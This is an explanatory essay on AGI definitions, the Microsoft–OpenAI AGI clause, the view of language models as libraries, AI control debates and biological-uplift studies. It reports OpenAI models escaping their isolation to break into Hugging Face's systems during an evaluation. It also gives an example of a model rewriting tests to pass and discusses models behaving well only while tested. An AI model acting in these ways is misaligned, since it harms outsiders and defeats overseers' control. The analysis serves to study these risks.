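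The phrase "economically valuable" is no clearer. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that it contains a value judgement, because economic value depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. For example, childcare by a parent at home may not count, although the same work by a nanny does.

The list of valuable work also changes. Around 1800 most Americans worked on farms, so today's tractors and harvesters outperform people at most of the work of that time, but nobody thinks they are intelligent. The charter can exclude them because they need drivers. Self-driving versions would be harder to exclude, since the charter uses the plural "systems" and doesn't require any one of them to do most of the work. A thousand narrow machines might together meet the definition without any general intelligence. But if the list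 includes only work that people still get paid for, the definition becomes harder to meet as machines improve, because each task they take over drops off the list.

Whether the definition includes physical work also makes a large difference. The charter doesn't exclude it, but Fortune (2025) describes OpenAI's public definition as covering most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks, done as well as a human or better. This version is easier to satisfy because the system needs no body and only has to match people.

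OpenAI has also defined AGI by ability instead of work, describing it in *Our vision for the future of AGI* as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Johnson asks which humans this means, what the systems must be smarter at, and what tools they may use. A system could meet one definition and not the other, since it could be smarter than people in general and still be unable to install a boiler.

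### Testing a machine at work

*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes an "Economic Turing Test" proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and passes if the employer decides to hire it. Mann would say that "transformative AI", the term he prefers to AGI, has arrived when AI can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

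This test settles the question of weights, and it is harder than an exam to pass by memorising answers, because an employer's problems are mostly new. But it measures whether an employer wants to hire the agent, which isn't quite the same as whether the agent does better work. An employer might hire an agent because it seems confident, and discover its mistakes a year later.

One could instead wait to see whether AI replaces workers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* treats economic definitions as indeterminate without such evidence. This evidence would be convincing but would probably come late, because a machine might be able to do a job for years before employers trusted it, regulators allowed it, or anyone connected it to the right software. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues separate what AI can do from how widely people deploy it and how much it changes society.

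The wording of the question also matters a great deal. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date by which machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation also requires deployment, but the survey asked only when each would be feasible. Much of the 69-year gap therefore seems to come from asking about whole occupations instead of tasks, even though occupations are presumably made up of tasks.

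A practical test could sample tasks from many occupations in proportion to pay, give them to AI systems and to professionals, and have clients judge the results without knowing who produced them. It would also need to include some whole jobs lasting several months, because employees have to notice what needs doing and remember what colleagues asked for months earlier, and separate tasks wouldn't test either ability.

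### The contract with Microsoft

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing. Under their agreement, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. This fitted OpenAI's stated aim of making AGI benefit everyone, but Microsoft could lose what it had paid for if OpenAI applied a vague definition of AGI loosely.

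In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the companies had agreed on a more concrete definition of AGI. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the contract required systems that could outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and generate the maximum returns due to early investors, about $100 billion. In the passage Willison quotes, the systems needed only the *ability* to generate these profits. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

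Profit is a poor measure of intelligence. Google's web search has almost certainly earned more than $100 billion, so a system that mostly retrieves pages would pass this half of the test. The same model could pass or fail depending on the price of electricity. The clause makes more sense as protection for investors, who would get their agreed returns before OpenAI could cut them off. Fletcher and Khan point out that a threshold like this may reward delay and vagueness even when the technology hasn't changed.

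The two companies replaced these terms in October 2025. Until then, Fortune reports, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Under the new agreement, which OpenAI (2025) summarised, an independent expert panel had to verify any such declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, so it no longer risked losing everything. But three things still depended on AGI:

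- Microsoft's exclusive rights, including the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its Azure cloud service, lasted until AGI.
- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods lasted until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
- OpenAI shared revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

OpenAI therefore had reasons to want AGI declared early, and Microsoft had reasons to want it declared late. The panel could protect Microsoft from a premature declaration. But as OpenAI described the process, it began only when OpenAI declared AGI, so the panel couldn't act if OpenAI made no declaration.

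In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement, published by Microsoft, that the contractual definition hadn't changed. Two months later, they apparently dropped it. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue until 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison concludes that the clause no longer applies, and Directions on Microsoft (2026), which analyses the company, reads the terms the same way. They are very likely right, though the announcement only summarises the contract.

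Fletcher and Khan report that Elon Musk claimed in his lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4 and two of its successors were already a form of AGI. Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology, so a court that agreed with him might have excluded these models from it.

OpenAI's leaders now rely less on the term AGI. According to The Decoder, Sam Altman, the chief executive, called it "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before he signed a contract that depended on it. He and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, now aim to build an autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and say they will define what that means when the time comes. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) finds that the principles Altman published in April 2026 emphasize AGI less than the charter does.

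### Early claims that AGI had arrived

Since 2023, people have claimed that AGI has arrived, mostly by standards unrelated to work. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a group of Microsoft researchers described GPT-4 as an early, incomplete version of AGI. They looked for reasoning, planning and learning across many fields, and tried to invent tasks that the model couldn't have met in training. In the best-known task, they asked it to draw a unicorn in a programming language meant for technical diagrams. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* observes that people largely agreed on what GPT-4 could do, and argued mostly about whether its behaviour counted as general intelligence.

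Later that year, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, went further in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. Their argument was mainly about breadth. Earlier AI systems did one task each, whereas language models could discuss almost any topic in many languages and follow instructions for tasks nobody had specifically trained them to do. They compared these models with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was very limited by later standards but already general-purpose. This is a reasonable use of "general", but it sets a low standard for "intelligence". On the "Levels of AGI" grid, the same models were only "Emerging".

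In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, made a similar claim using a very different standard. Fortune (2026) reports that the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could start a technology company and grow it to $1 billion in value. "I think we've achieved AGI," Huang answered, adding that Fridman hadn't said the company must keep its value forever. A company can briefly be worth $1 billion because investors are excited about it, so this standard has the same weakness as the profit threshold. It is also much narrower than most definitions, since founding a company doesn't require the full range of human abilities.

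### The case in *Nature*

"Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear", a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, makes the most careful case that general intelligence has arrived. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science, start from the common idea that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Johnson explains in an article for the University of California that they require both breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within each.

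They consider three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation. In one study, people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real humans. The second is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several subjects. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They think the best language models have reached the first two levels, and that it would be unfair to demand the third of machines because few people ever reach it.

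Chen also blames part of the disagreement on people who confuse AGI with superintelligence and expect it to know everything and solve every problem, which no human can do. He and his colleagues reject profitability as a standard because they see it as a possible result of intelligence rather than part of it. They think AGI has arrived, but they therefore disagree with OpenAI's charter about what it means.

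Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes replies to several objections to the claim that general intelligence has arrived. One objection is that language models don't set their own goals. The reply is that "intelligence does not require autonomy", since people would still call an oracle intelligent if it answered correctly but spoke only when asked. Another objection is that models learn from far more data than children do. The reply is that a chess master who took ten years to learn the game plays as well as one who took a year. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency of learning, so for him, accepting that models need more data concedes the argument. This disagreement is about what "intelligence" means, so further tests of the models could not settle it.

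The philosophers who commented on Daily Nous were mostly unconvinced. Daniel Story pointed out that the *Nature* comment defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but then calls it "anthropocentric bias" to expect a system to do human tasks that need a body. The complaint is fair, although limiting the definition to tasks a person can do through text could avoid it.

Tim Maudlin brought up a lookup table like Ned Block's, and added that people infer one another's intelligence from behaviour because they know they are dealing with human brains, and that using knowledge of how a machine works isn't bias. He is right about the inference, but a table that nobody could build is weak evidence about actual models, which can solve some problems whose answers nobody has entered. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the dispute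 to functionalism, the theory that a mind is defined by what it does, not by what it is made of. People who reject that theory will reject the claim in *Nature* whatever the models can do.

### Marcus and his colleagues reply

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, replied in *Nature* with two co-authors. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that people who announce AGI have weakened the term. They say it originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, but some people now use it for high scores on benchmarks, which developers can train for, and others for the ability to do a large share of paid work.

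Their best evidence is an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still answered confidently. This overconfidence matters for work as well as for intelligence, because an employee who can't tell when to ask for help needs constant supervision.

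Other parts of the reply are weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence, but they take their original standard partly from Legg and Hutter, whose measure depends entirely on behaviour. They conclude from 2023 studies that AI can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical occupation, but those studies are too old to describe the systems of 2026. They also cite an estimate that automation by AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. However, productivity depends on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on what it can do.

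### "Welcome to the AGI era"

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might look back in a few years and decide that AGI arrived with about this model. Axios reports that he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Information Age, he emphasized Astra's ability to operate a computer, including filling in forms and working through spreadsheets faster than a person. This is close to the charter's emphasis on work, but he didn't claim that Astra outperforms humans at most work.

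Altman was less enthusiastic. Before the release, he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also suggested it was "sort of" here, or at least close. Three days after the launch, Huang posted that "AGI has arrived", this time without giving a definition. According to Fortune (2026), Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. He does, since OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips.

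Marcus also accused Huang of trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accepts that Huang's post looked more like marketing than measurement, but it also criticises Marcus. Marcus had helped write the ten-part definition, but then cited ten requirements from a bet he had made. Some of these sound more like superintelligence, so he may be asking for more than his own definition requires.

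In *On Progress Toward AGI*, a physics forum discussion, gleem quotes Marcus as calling Astra apparently a genuine advance. Marcus also says he feels vindicated that it builds symbolic models of the games it plays, an approach he has long recommended. The ARC Prize Foundation takes a similar position. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, says on OpenAI's launch page that Astra is the best model it has ever tested, but the foundation declines to call Astra AGI despite its near-perfect score with one harness. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the games measure only one part of intelligence. He expects people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

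### Is AGI an essentially contested concept?

In the 1950s the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested" concepts such as art and democracy. Competent speakers keep disagreeing about how to apply these concepts because they use the words to praise as well as to describe. For example, people argue about whether a country is a democracy even when they agree about how it holds elections.

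*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that AGI is at least partly like this. "Intelligence" is a term of praise for something with many components, and rivals weigh those components differently. Whoever sets the definition also decides when people can announce that AGI has arrived, and that announcement can affect share prices, funding and regulation. The paper concludes that more evidence about what AI can do won't be enough to end the disagreement.

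Different readings of the term benefit different parties. An early arrival helps Nvidia sell chips, and Walsh thinks OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Under the old contract, a late arrival suited Microsoft. Critics also have a stake, since a sceptic who has predicted for years that language models won't lead to AGI would rather not see the term applied to one. These interests are a good reason not to let an interested party be the only judge, though, as the paper acknowledges, they don't show that anyone's definition is wrong.

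The argument from contested concepts can also be taken too far, because evidence about capabilities can still settle many cases. People dispute whether some countries are democracies, but nobody competent thinks an absolute monarchy is one. Similarly, a pocket calculator isn't an AGI by any serious definition, and a machine that could do everything any person can, and learn it as quickly, would satisfy nearly all of them. The dispute is hardest to settle for systems like Astra, which clearly pass some tests and fail or haven't taken others.

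Some definitions are better than others, even if people disagree about which to use. A useful one should make clear what would count against the claim, let outsiders check it, and give the same result for the same machine unless something relevant has changed. Huang's post in September fails the first test. The $100 billion threshold fails the third, because a price war could mean that a system no longer counts as AGI even though the system itself hasn't changed. The charter does better than either, but it doesn't specify which work to include, how to weight it, or how to compare the system with humans, so two honest people could test the same system and reach opposite conclusions.

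### The four systems at work

Neither a web search engine nor a chess engine is an AGI by the charter's definition. A search engine makes many workers more productive, but it isn't autonomous, because somebody still has to decide what to look for and what to do with the results. A chess engine can work alone and outperforms every human at chess, but very few people earn a living playing chess.

GPT-5 can do many of the tasks in office jobs, but it almost certainly falls short of OpenAI's definition. Because it hallucinates and lacks lasting memory, it would struggle to hold most jobs for more than a few days without close supervision.

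Whether GPT-6 Astra meets OpenAI's definition depends on what counts as work. If physical jobs count, it doesn't, because it can't cook, build or nurse, and such jobs make up a large part of any economy. If only computer work counts, the question is open. Axios describes demonstrations in which Astra formatted a legal contract, and OpenAI says it can also lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return. People are paid to do these tasks, but OpenAI chose the examples, and they don't show how often Astra makes serious mistakes or whether it could run a law office for a year.

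## The argument that language models are libraries, and what it implies for risk

Some social scientists and computer scientists argue that a large language model is a way for people to use what other people have written, like a library or a printing press, and not an early version of an intelligent agent. They reject the assumption, shared by most people who argue about whether GPT-6 Astra is an AGI, that a language model is the kind of thing that could be one. One of these scientists concludes that it makes little sense to fear losing control of such a model.

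### From parrots to cultural technologies

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, presents an early version of this view. It describes a language model as a system that strings words together according to patterns in its training text, without reference to what the words mean. Readers supply the meaning themselves, because they expect text to come from somebody who meant something by it. The paper warns about biased training data, the environmental harm from training, and fluent text that misleads people.

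The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans compare models to two groups of useful older inventions in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). Cultural technologies, such as writing, print and internet search, give people access to information that others have recorded. Social technologies, such as markets, bureaucracies and elections, compress what millions of people know or want into a usable summary. For example, a café owner who sees the price of coffee rise can buy less of it without knowing that frost has damaged a harvest. The price is a "lossy" summary, meaning that nobody can recover the details from it.

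A large model is a lossy summary of its training text, but people can also use it to rework that text, for example by turning ornate prose into plain language. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly drawing on the work of thousands of earlier applicants. An agent perceives a changing world, acts on it, revises its beliefs and sets itself new goals. Farrell and colleagues think that large models are fundamentally different from agents and that more data and computing power won't change this. They accept that some other kind of AI system might one day be an agent.

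Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, adds a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun. Intelligence belongs to individuals and dies with them, while intellect is intelligence that a community has stored in signs, rules and habits. Barzun's example is the alphabet, which millions of people can learn even though they could never have invented it. Shalizi thinks models offer intellect, not creative intelligence. Barzun's distinction is close to the one between crystallised and fluid ability.

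The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are also sceptical about superintelligence, but for different reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to become much more capable and compare it to general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They think its effects will depend mainly on how people deploy it.

### From "library" to "safe"

Shalizi writes that worrying about models becoming uncontrollable general intelligences makes about as much sense as having nightmares about card catalogues going feral. The argument behind the joke seems to be:

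1. Large models reorganise text that people wrote.
2. A system that reorganises text has no goals, just as a library has none.
3. People can lose control only of something that has goals.
4. So fears of losing control of large models are misplaced.

The joint paper with Farrell, Gopnik and Evans is more cautious. It says that talk of superintelligent agents distracts people from the real problems of large models, but leaves open what to do if real agents appear.

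"Reorganising human text" is a good description of what a model learns from predicting text, but it fits reinforcement learning less well, because there the model also learns from its own attempts at problems. If a new mathematical proof by a model only reorganises existing mathematics, then so do proofs by human mathematicians. Shalizi also denies that models are reasoning systems, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which they solve problems they can't have seen.

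People can lose control of things that have no goals, as the comparison with social technologies shows. Before the financial crisis of 2008, central banks managed the economy through a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market. The crisis happened even though markets and statistics have no goals. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) gives a much worse example from Maoist China, where provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

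If models resemble markets and bureaucracies, people should expect some loss of control. Farrell and Shalizi would probably agree, since they write that these systems often seem monstrous to the people they harm. But they reject the idea of a machine that pursues its own ends.

### Misinformation, credit and concentrated power

The library view is most useful for understanding harms that don't depend on a model having goals, such as misinformation. Developers train models to do well on average, so models tend to be least accurate in situations that were rare in the training data. Someone with an unusual illness may get a worse answer than someone with flu, without any warning that it is less reliable. Developers can also create gaps deliberately. Farrell and Shalizi mention that Chinese models such as DeepSeek avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre, and suggest that officials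 who rely on such models may overlook problems that don't fit the official story.

Another risk is conflict over who gets the credit and the money. Writers and publishers need each other, but each side earns more when the other is paid less. Large models make this conflict worse, because they process everyone's writing at once and a few companies own them. The library view makes the writers' complaint easier to understand, because it treats a model's owner as a publisher, and publishers are expected to pay writers. People who think of a model as a mind may not see what its owner could owe writers, since nobody expects a well-read friend to pay the author of every book she has learned from.

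Farrell and Shalizi use the nineteenth-century Chicago grain market to show how a summary can give power to the people who control it. Buyers relied on broad grades of grain instead of inspecting every load. The owners of grain elevators, who bought from the farmers, mixed just enough good grain into poor grain for the whole lot to qualify for a better grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to organise against a system that looked technical and was rigged in ways that were hard to explain. A company that decides how a model ranks sources or describes political disputes could have a similar advantage.

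Societies have dealt with such problems before, using libel law and peer review for print, and deposit insurance and securities regulation for markets. Farrell and colleagues stress that building these safeguards took long, deliberate effort.

Farrell and Shalizi are also right that exaggerated beliefs about AI can do harm. They describe a conversation one of them had with someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the US federal administration. When asked whether firing large numbers of experts would endanger national security, this person said it didn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of the jobs anyway. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how someone can use a prediction about AI to justify firing people before the prediction has come true.

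### What tools and task training change

Shalizi says that models don't have goals even in the way a thermostat does. A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a target and runs the heating until they match. A language model on its own produces some text and stops. But a developer can connect it to a program that runs the code it writes, sends back any error messages, and repeats this until the code passes a set of tests. The combined system compares the result with a target and keeps acting until they match, so it has a goal by Shalizi's standard.

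He argues that telling a model to be an agent only makes it produce the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent. This may be true, but it matters less once a program runs that text as commands. If the text includes a command to delete a file, the program deletes the file whether or not the model has any desires.

Reinforcement learning makes models even less like libraries. Suppose that in 100 attempts to repair a faulty program, a model gives up 60 times, fails 30 times, repairs the program 8 times, and twice rewrites the tests so that the program passes. If the developers want working programs but reward every pass, training makes all ten passing attempts more likely, including the two in which the model rewrote the tests. Shalizi acknowledges in a footnote that developers can train a model away from the patterns of its original text, and that learning from human feedback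 does this to some extent. He gives this too little weight, because the comparison with a library depends on the model reproducing what people wrote.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during an internal security evaluation, OpenAI models with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A library can't take actions like these. WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that some experts responded that OpenAI was wrongly blaming the technology. They have a point, since OpenAI chose the safeguards and built the test, but a company can lose control of its system and still be fully responsible for the accident.

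In *AI as Social Technology*, published before the breach, Farrell and Shalizi call it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They point out that an optimising procedure adjusts a model's weights during training, but the finished model isn't itself an optimiser. The distinction is fair, but the finished model can still have habits that served the training target, such as rewriting tests. They also cite research suggesting that models become more incoherent, a "hot mess", the longer they reason, and that scaling doesn't readily fix this. If that continues, a model is less likely to carry out a secret plan over several years, though it could still do serious damage in a weekend.

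### Access and power

Narayanan and Kapoor's reply is stronger because it doesn't depend on models being libraries. They argue that the danger comes from power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than from intelligence itself. A simple program that controls a power station can do more harm than a highly intelligent one that can only print chess moves.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the worry about superintelligence into two steps. More capable systems gain more power, and powerful systems then escape human control. People with this worry usually doubt anyone can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Their methods include giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring it, making its actions reversible,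 and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that control without alignment doesn't even seem particularly hard.

They are right that access matters, but access depends partly on ability. Companies have a reason to give a more capable system more access, because it can then do more useful work. A capable system may also find access that nobody meant to give it, as happened in July.

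Narayanan and Kapoor expect testing to catch dangerous systems early. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with an important decision. This assumes that failures during testing are small and easy to notice. But a test of hacking ability can harm outsiders, and a system might behave well only while people are testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they call it "a mere engineering problem" and note that testers can examine a model's internals. It may well be one, but developers could still release a system before solving it.

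They also expect agents that pursue a single goal over a long period to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended situations. Their example is a boat-racing program that kept circling to hit the same targets for points and never finished the race. The July breach shows that an agent can be effective enough to harm outsiders, but it doesn't refute their expectation because it happened during a narrow task.

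They also argue that market pressure can favour caution. Among companies developing self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they admit that the market worked much less well for social media, where harms are hard to trace to a particular product. AI agents could resemble either industry.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who use AI. But if AI is always compared with people using the latest AI, superintelligence becomes almost impossible by definition. Genewein and colleagues therefore give their human experts only the technology of 2010. The argument also has limits in chess, where Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a person working with an engine can hardly do better than accept its moves. If the same became true of company strategy or military planning,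 people would officially remain in charge while the machine made the decisions.

They think few tasks are like chess, where AI far outperforms people. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, and either prediction could prove them wrong. They wouldn't count an experiment in which AI persuades people to give a £20 bonus to charity as evidence against the second prediction, since people often donate willingly.

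*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI could have gradual effects at first without being like earlier technologies. This is correct, but by "normal" Narayanan and Kapoor mean that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. They say in their guide that they aren't sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones.

They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until further measurements settled the question. Even on their account, the risk deserves investigation.

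### "It already knows everything, and nothing has happened"

The opposite mistake is to argue that superintelligence must be safe because language models already know more than any person and nothing terrible has happened. This argument relies on the everyday idea that superintelligence means knowing everything.

Both premises are probably true, but the conclusion follows only if superintelligence means knowing a lot. In Bostrom's sense, it also means being far better than people at planning, invention and persuasion, so the safety of a system that only retrieves knowledge is little evidence about whether a superintelligence would be safe.

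A better version of the argument relies on failed predictions about AI instead of claims about knowledge. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people widely expected AI to manipulate elections, but that this hasn't happened. Narayanan, in slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, recalls that in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect radiology to grow for decades.

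This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions about what AI will do to society, but a weaker reason to feel safe, because for most of the time since ChatGPT appeared, people used language models mainly through a chat window and carried out any actions themselves. The record covers systems with the abilities and access they had then, and both are increasing. Knowledge alone might also be dangerous if a reader wants to build a biological weapon and can use the answer.

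The two mistakes lead to opposite policies. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that restricting powerful AI to a few organisations might help contain a superintelligence, but would concentrate power in those organisations. Spreading AI widely would reduce that concentration, but could release a dangerous system that nobody can recall. A government that wrongly dismisses one of these risks may make it worse.

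Opinion polls about superintelligence are hard to interpret for the same reason. Two people may agree that a perfect encyclopedia would be safe and that a machine that hacks on its own would be dangerous, yet answer differently because they have different machines in mind. A pollster could separate these meanings by first asking which existing systems count as superintelligent. Anyone who includes a web search engine is probably defining superintelligence by knowledge.

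### Libraries and agents among the four systems

The library view fits a web search engine almost perfectly. The engine pursues no goals, but it can still spread false claims, take readers away from the publishers whose pages it summarises, and give its owner power over what people see.

A chess engine isn't a library. It pursues a goal with superhuman skill, but it is harmless because it can affect only the board.

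GPT-5 in a chat window fits the library view fairly well, since a person decides what to do with each answer. The same model fits it much less well when it has access to someone's email and files. GPT-6 Astra fits it worst, because OpenAI promotes it for its ability to operate a computer. How dangerous Astra is depends on its abilities and also on which computers people let it use, how closely they watch it, and whether it can get into other computers.

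## Biological weapons: access to information against ability to use it

Researchers have measured how much language models help people find information about biological weapons and how much they help beginners do real laboratory work, and the results differ.

Public debate often ignores this difference. A model can do more than find information. For example, it can explain why an experiment failed. Some people overlook this when they say that a model adds nothing because everything an attacker needs is already on the internet, which is a natural conclusion for anyone who sees a model as a library. Others say that models must be dangerous because they now outscore virologists in exams, but they are assuming that anyone who gets the right answer can act on it.

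### Why the control group gets the internet

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the best alternative, usually an internet search. Suppose 12 out of 100 beginners complete a task with the internet alone, and 18 out of 100 complete it with the internet and a model. The uplift is 1.5-fold, or six percentage points. If only 1 out of 100 beginners succeeded with neither, comparing the model's users with that group would give an 18-fold uplift, but most of it would come from internet access.

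In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI gave the control group internet access because many sources on biological threats are already online. The study therefore measures what the model adds to internet access, so a web search engine has zero uplift by definition, however useful an attacker might find it. OpenAI also tested people using the model, instead of only questioning the model itself, because people can rephrase a question, correct a mistake and follow up.

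### Access to information: the studies of 2024

RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) describes an exercise in which teams of experts played malicious groups and planned a hypothetical attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk", but the exercise had only 15 teams. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies, gives the result as p = 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time.

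OpenAI's study had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. They completed five written research tasks, which graders scored without knowing who had used GPT-4. Accuracy was 0.88 points out of ten higher for experts who used GPT-4 and 0.25 points higher for students who did, but neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-4 didn't save time either. The experts used a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions, so the public version might have helped them less.

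These results gave some support to the view that the internet already supplied the information. OpenAI noted that participants found detailed instructions online more easily than it had expected. But its study could detect only very large effects, and Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned against treating either one as conclusive. Both studies graded written work, so they couldn't show whether anyone could carry out a plan.

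Later models helped more with such work. The comparison of uplift studies lists a 2025 Anthropic trial in which people scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) points out that some earlier uplift studies had only 8 to 10 participants, so these figures may be imprecise.

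### The Virology Capabilities Test

Experiments often fail, and written instructions don't always explain why. In the Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the non-profit SecureBio, test-takers must work out what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Zhang and colleagues used a format in which each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and the test-taker must pick out all the true ones. Someone who marked ten statements at random would get them all right about once in a thousand tries.

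| Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Expert virologists, on questions in their own speciality | 22% |
| Novices using language models | 28% |
| Best models alone, earlier result | about 45% |
| Latest models alone, May 2026 | 55–61% |

The 45% comes from *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, a summary of an interview, and the other scores come from Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Not every developer gives its model the whole test. The makers of Beam, who count 279 questions in the test, left out 172 because those include images.

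The experts could use the internet, but not language models or colleagues, and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. They still got fewer than a quarter right, so models probably do more than repeat what a quick search would find.

The 80,000 Hours interview has a section called "The end of the 'tacit knowledge' barrier". Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. The test covers practical problems, but in written questions where somebody has already noticed that the experiment went wrong, described it in technical language and supplied the possible explanations. A beginner in a laboratory has to do all of this alone, and may not realise that anything is wrong.

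The 28% for novices using models is also surprisingly low, since the models did much better alone. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on many of their tests. Their 57 novices worked on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But *Novice Uplift?*, an essay on the study, puts the accuracy behind the 4.16 figure at about 5% without models and 17% with them, so the novices still got most answers wrong.

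In medicine, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) similarly reports that models alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group. A test of a model alone therefore doesn't measure how much the model helps a person, though it may still be relevant to what an AI agent could do by itself.

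### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of how much AI helps people do laboratory work, a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the work of producing a virus, using a harmless one. Of these people, 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody told them which methods or materials to use. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

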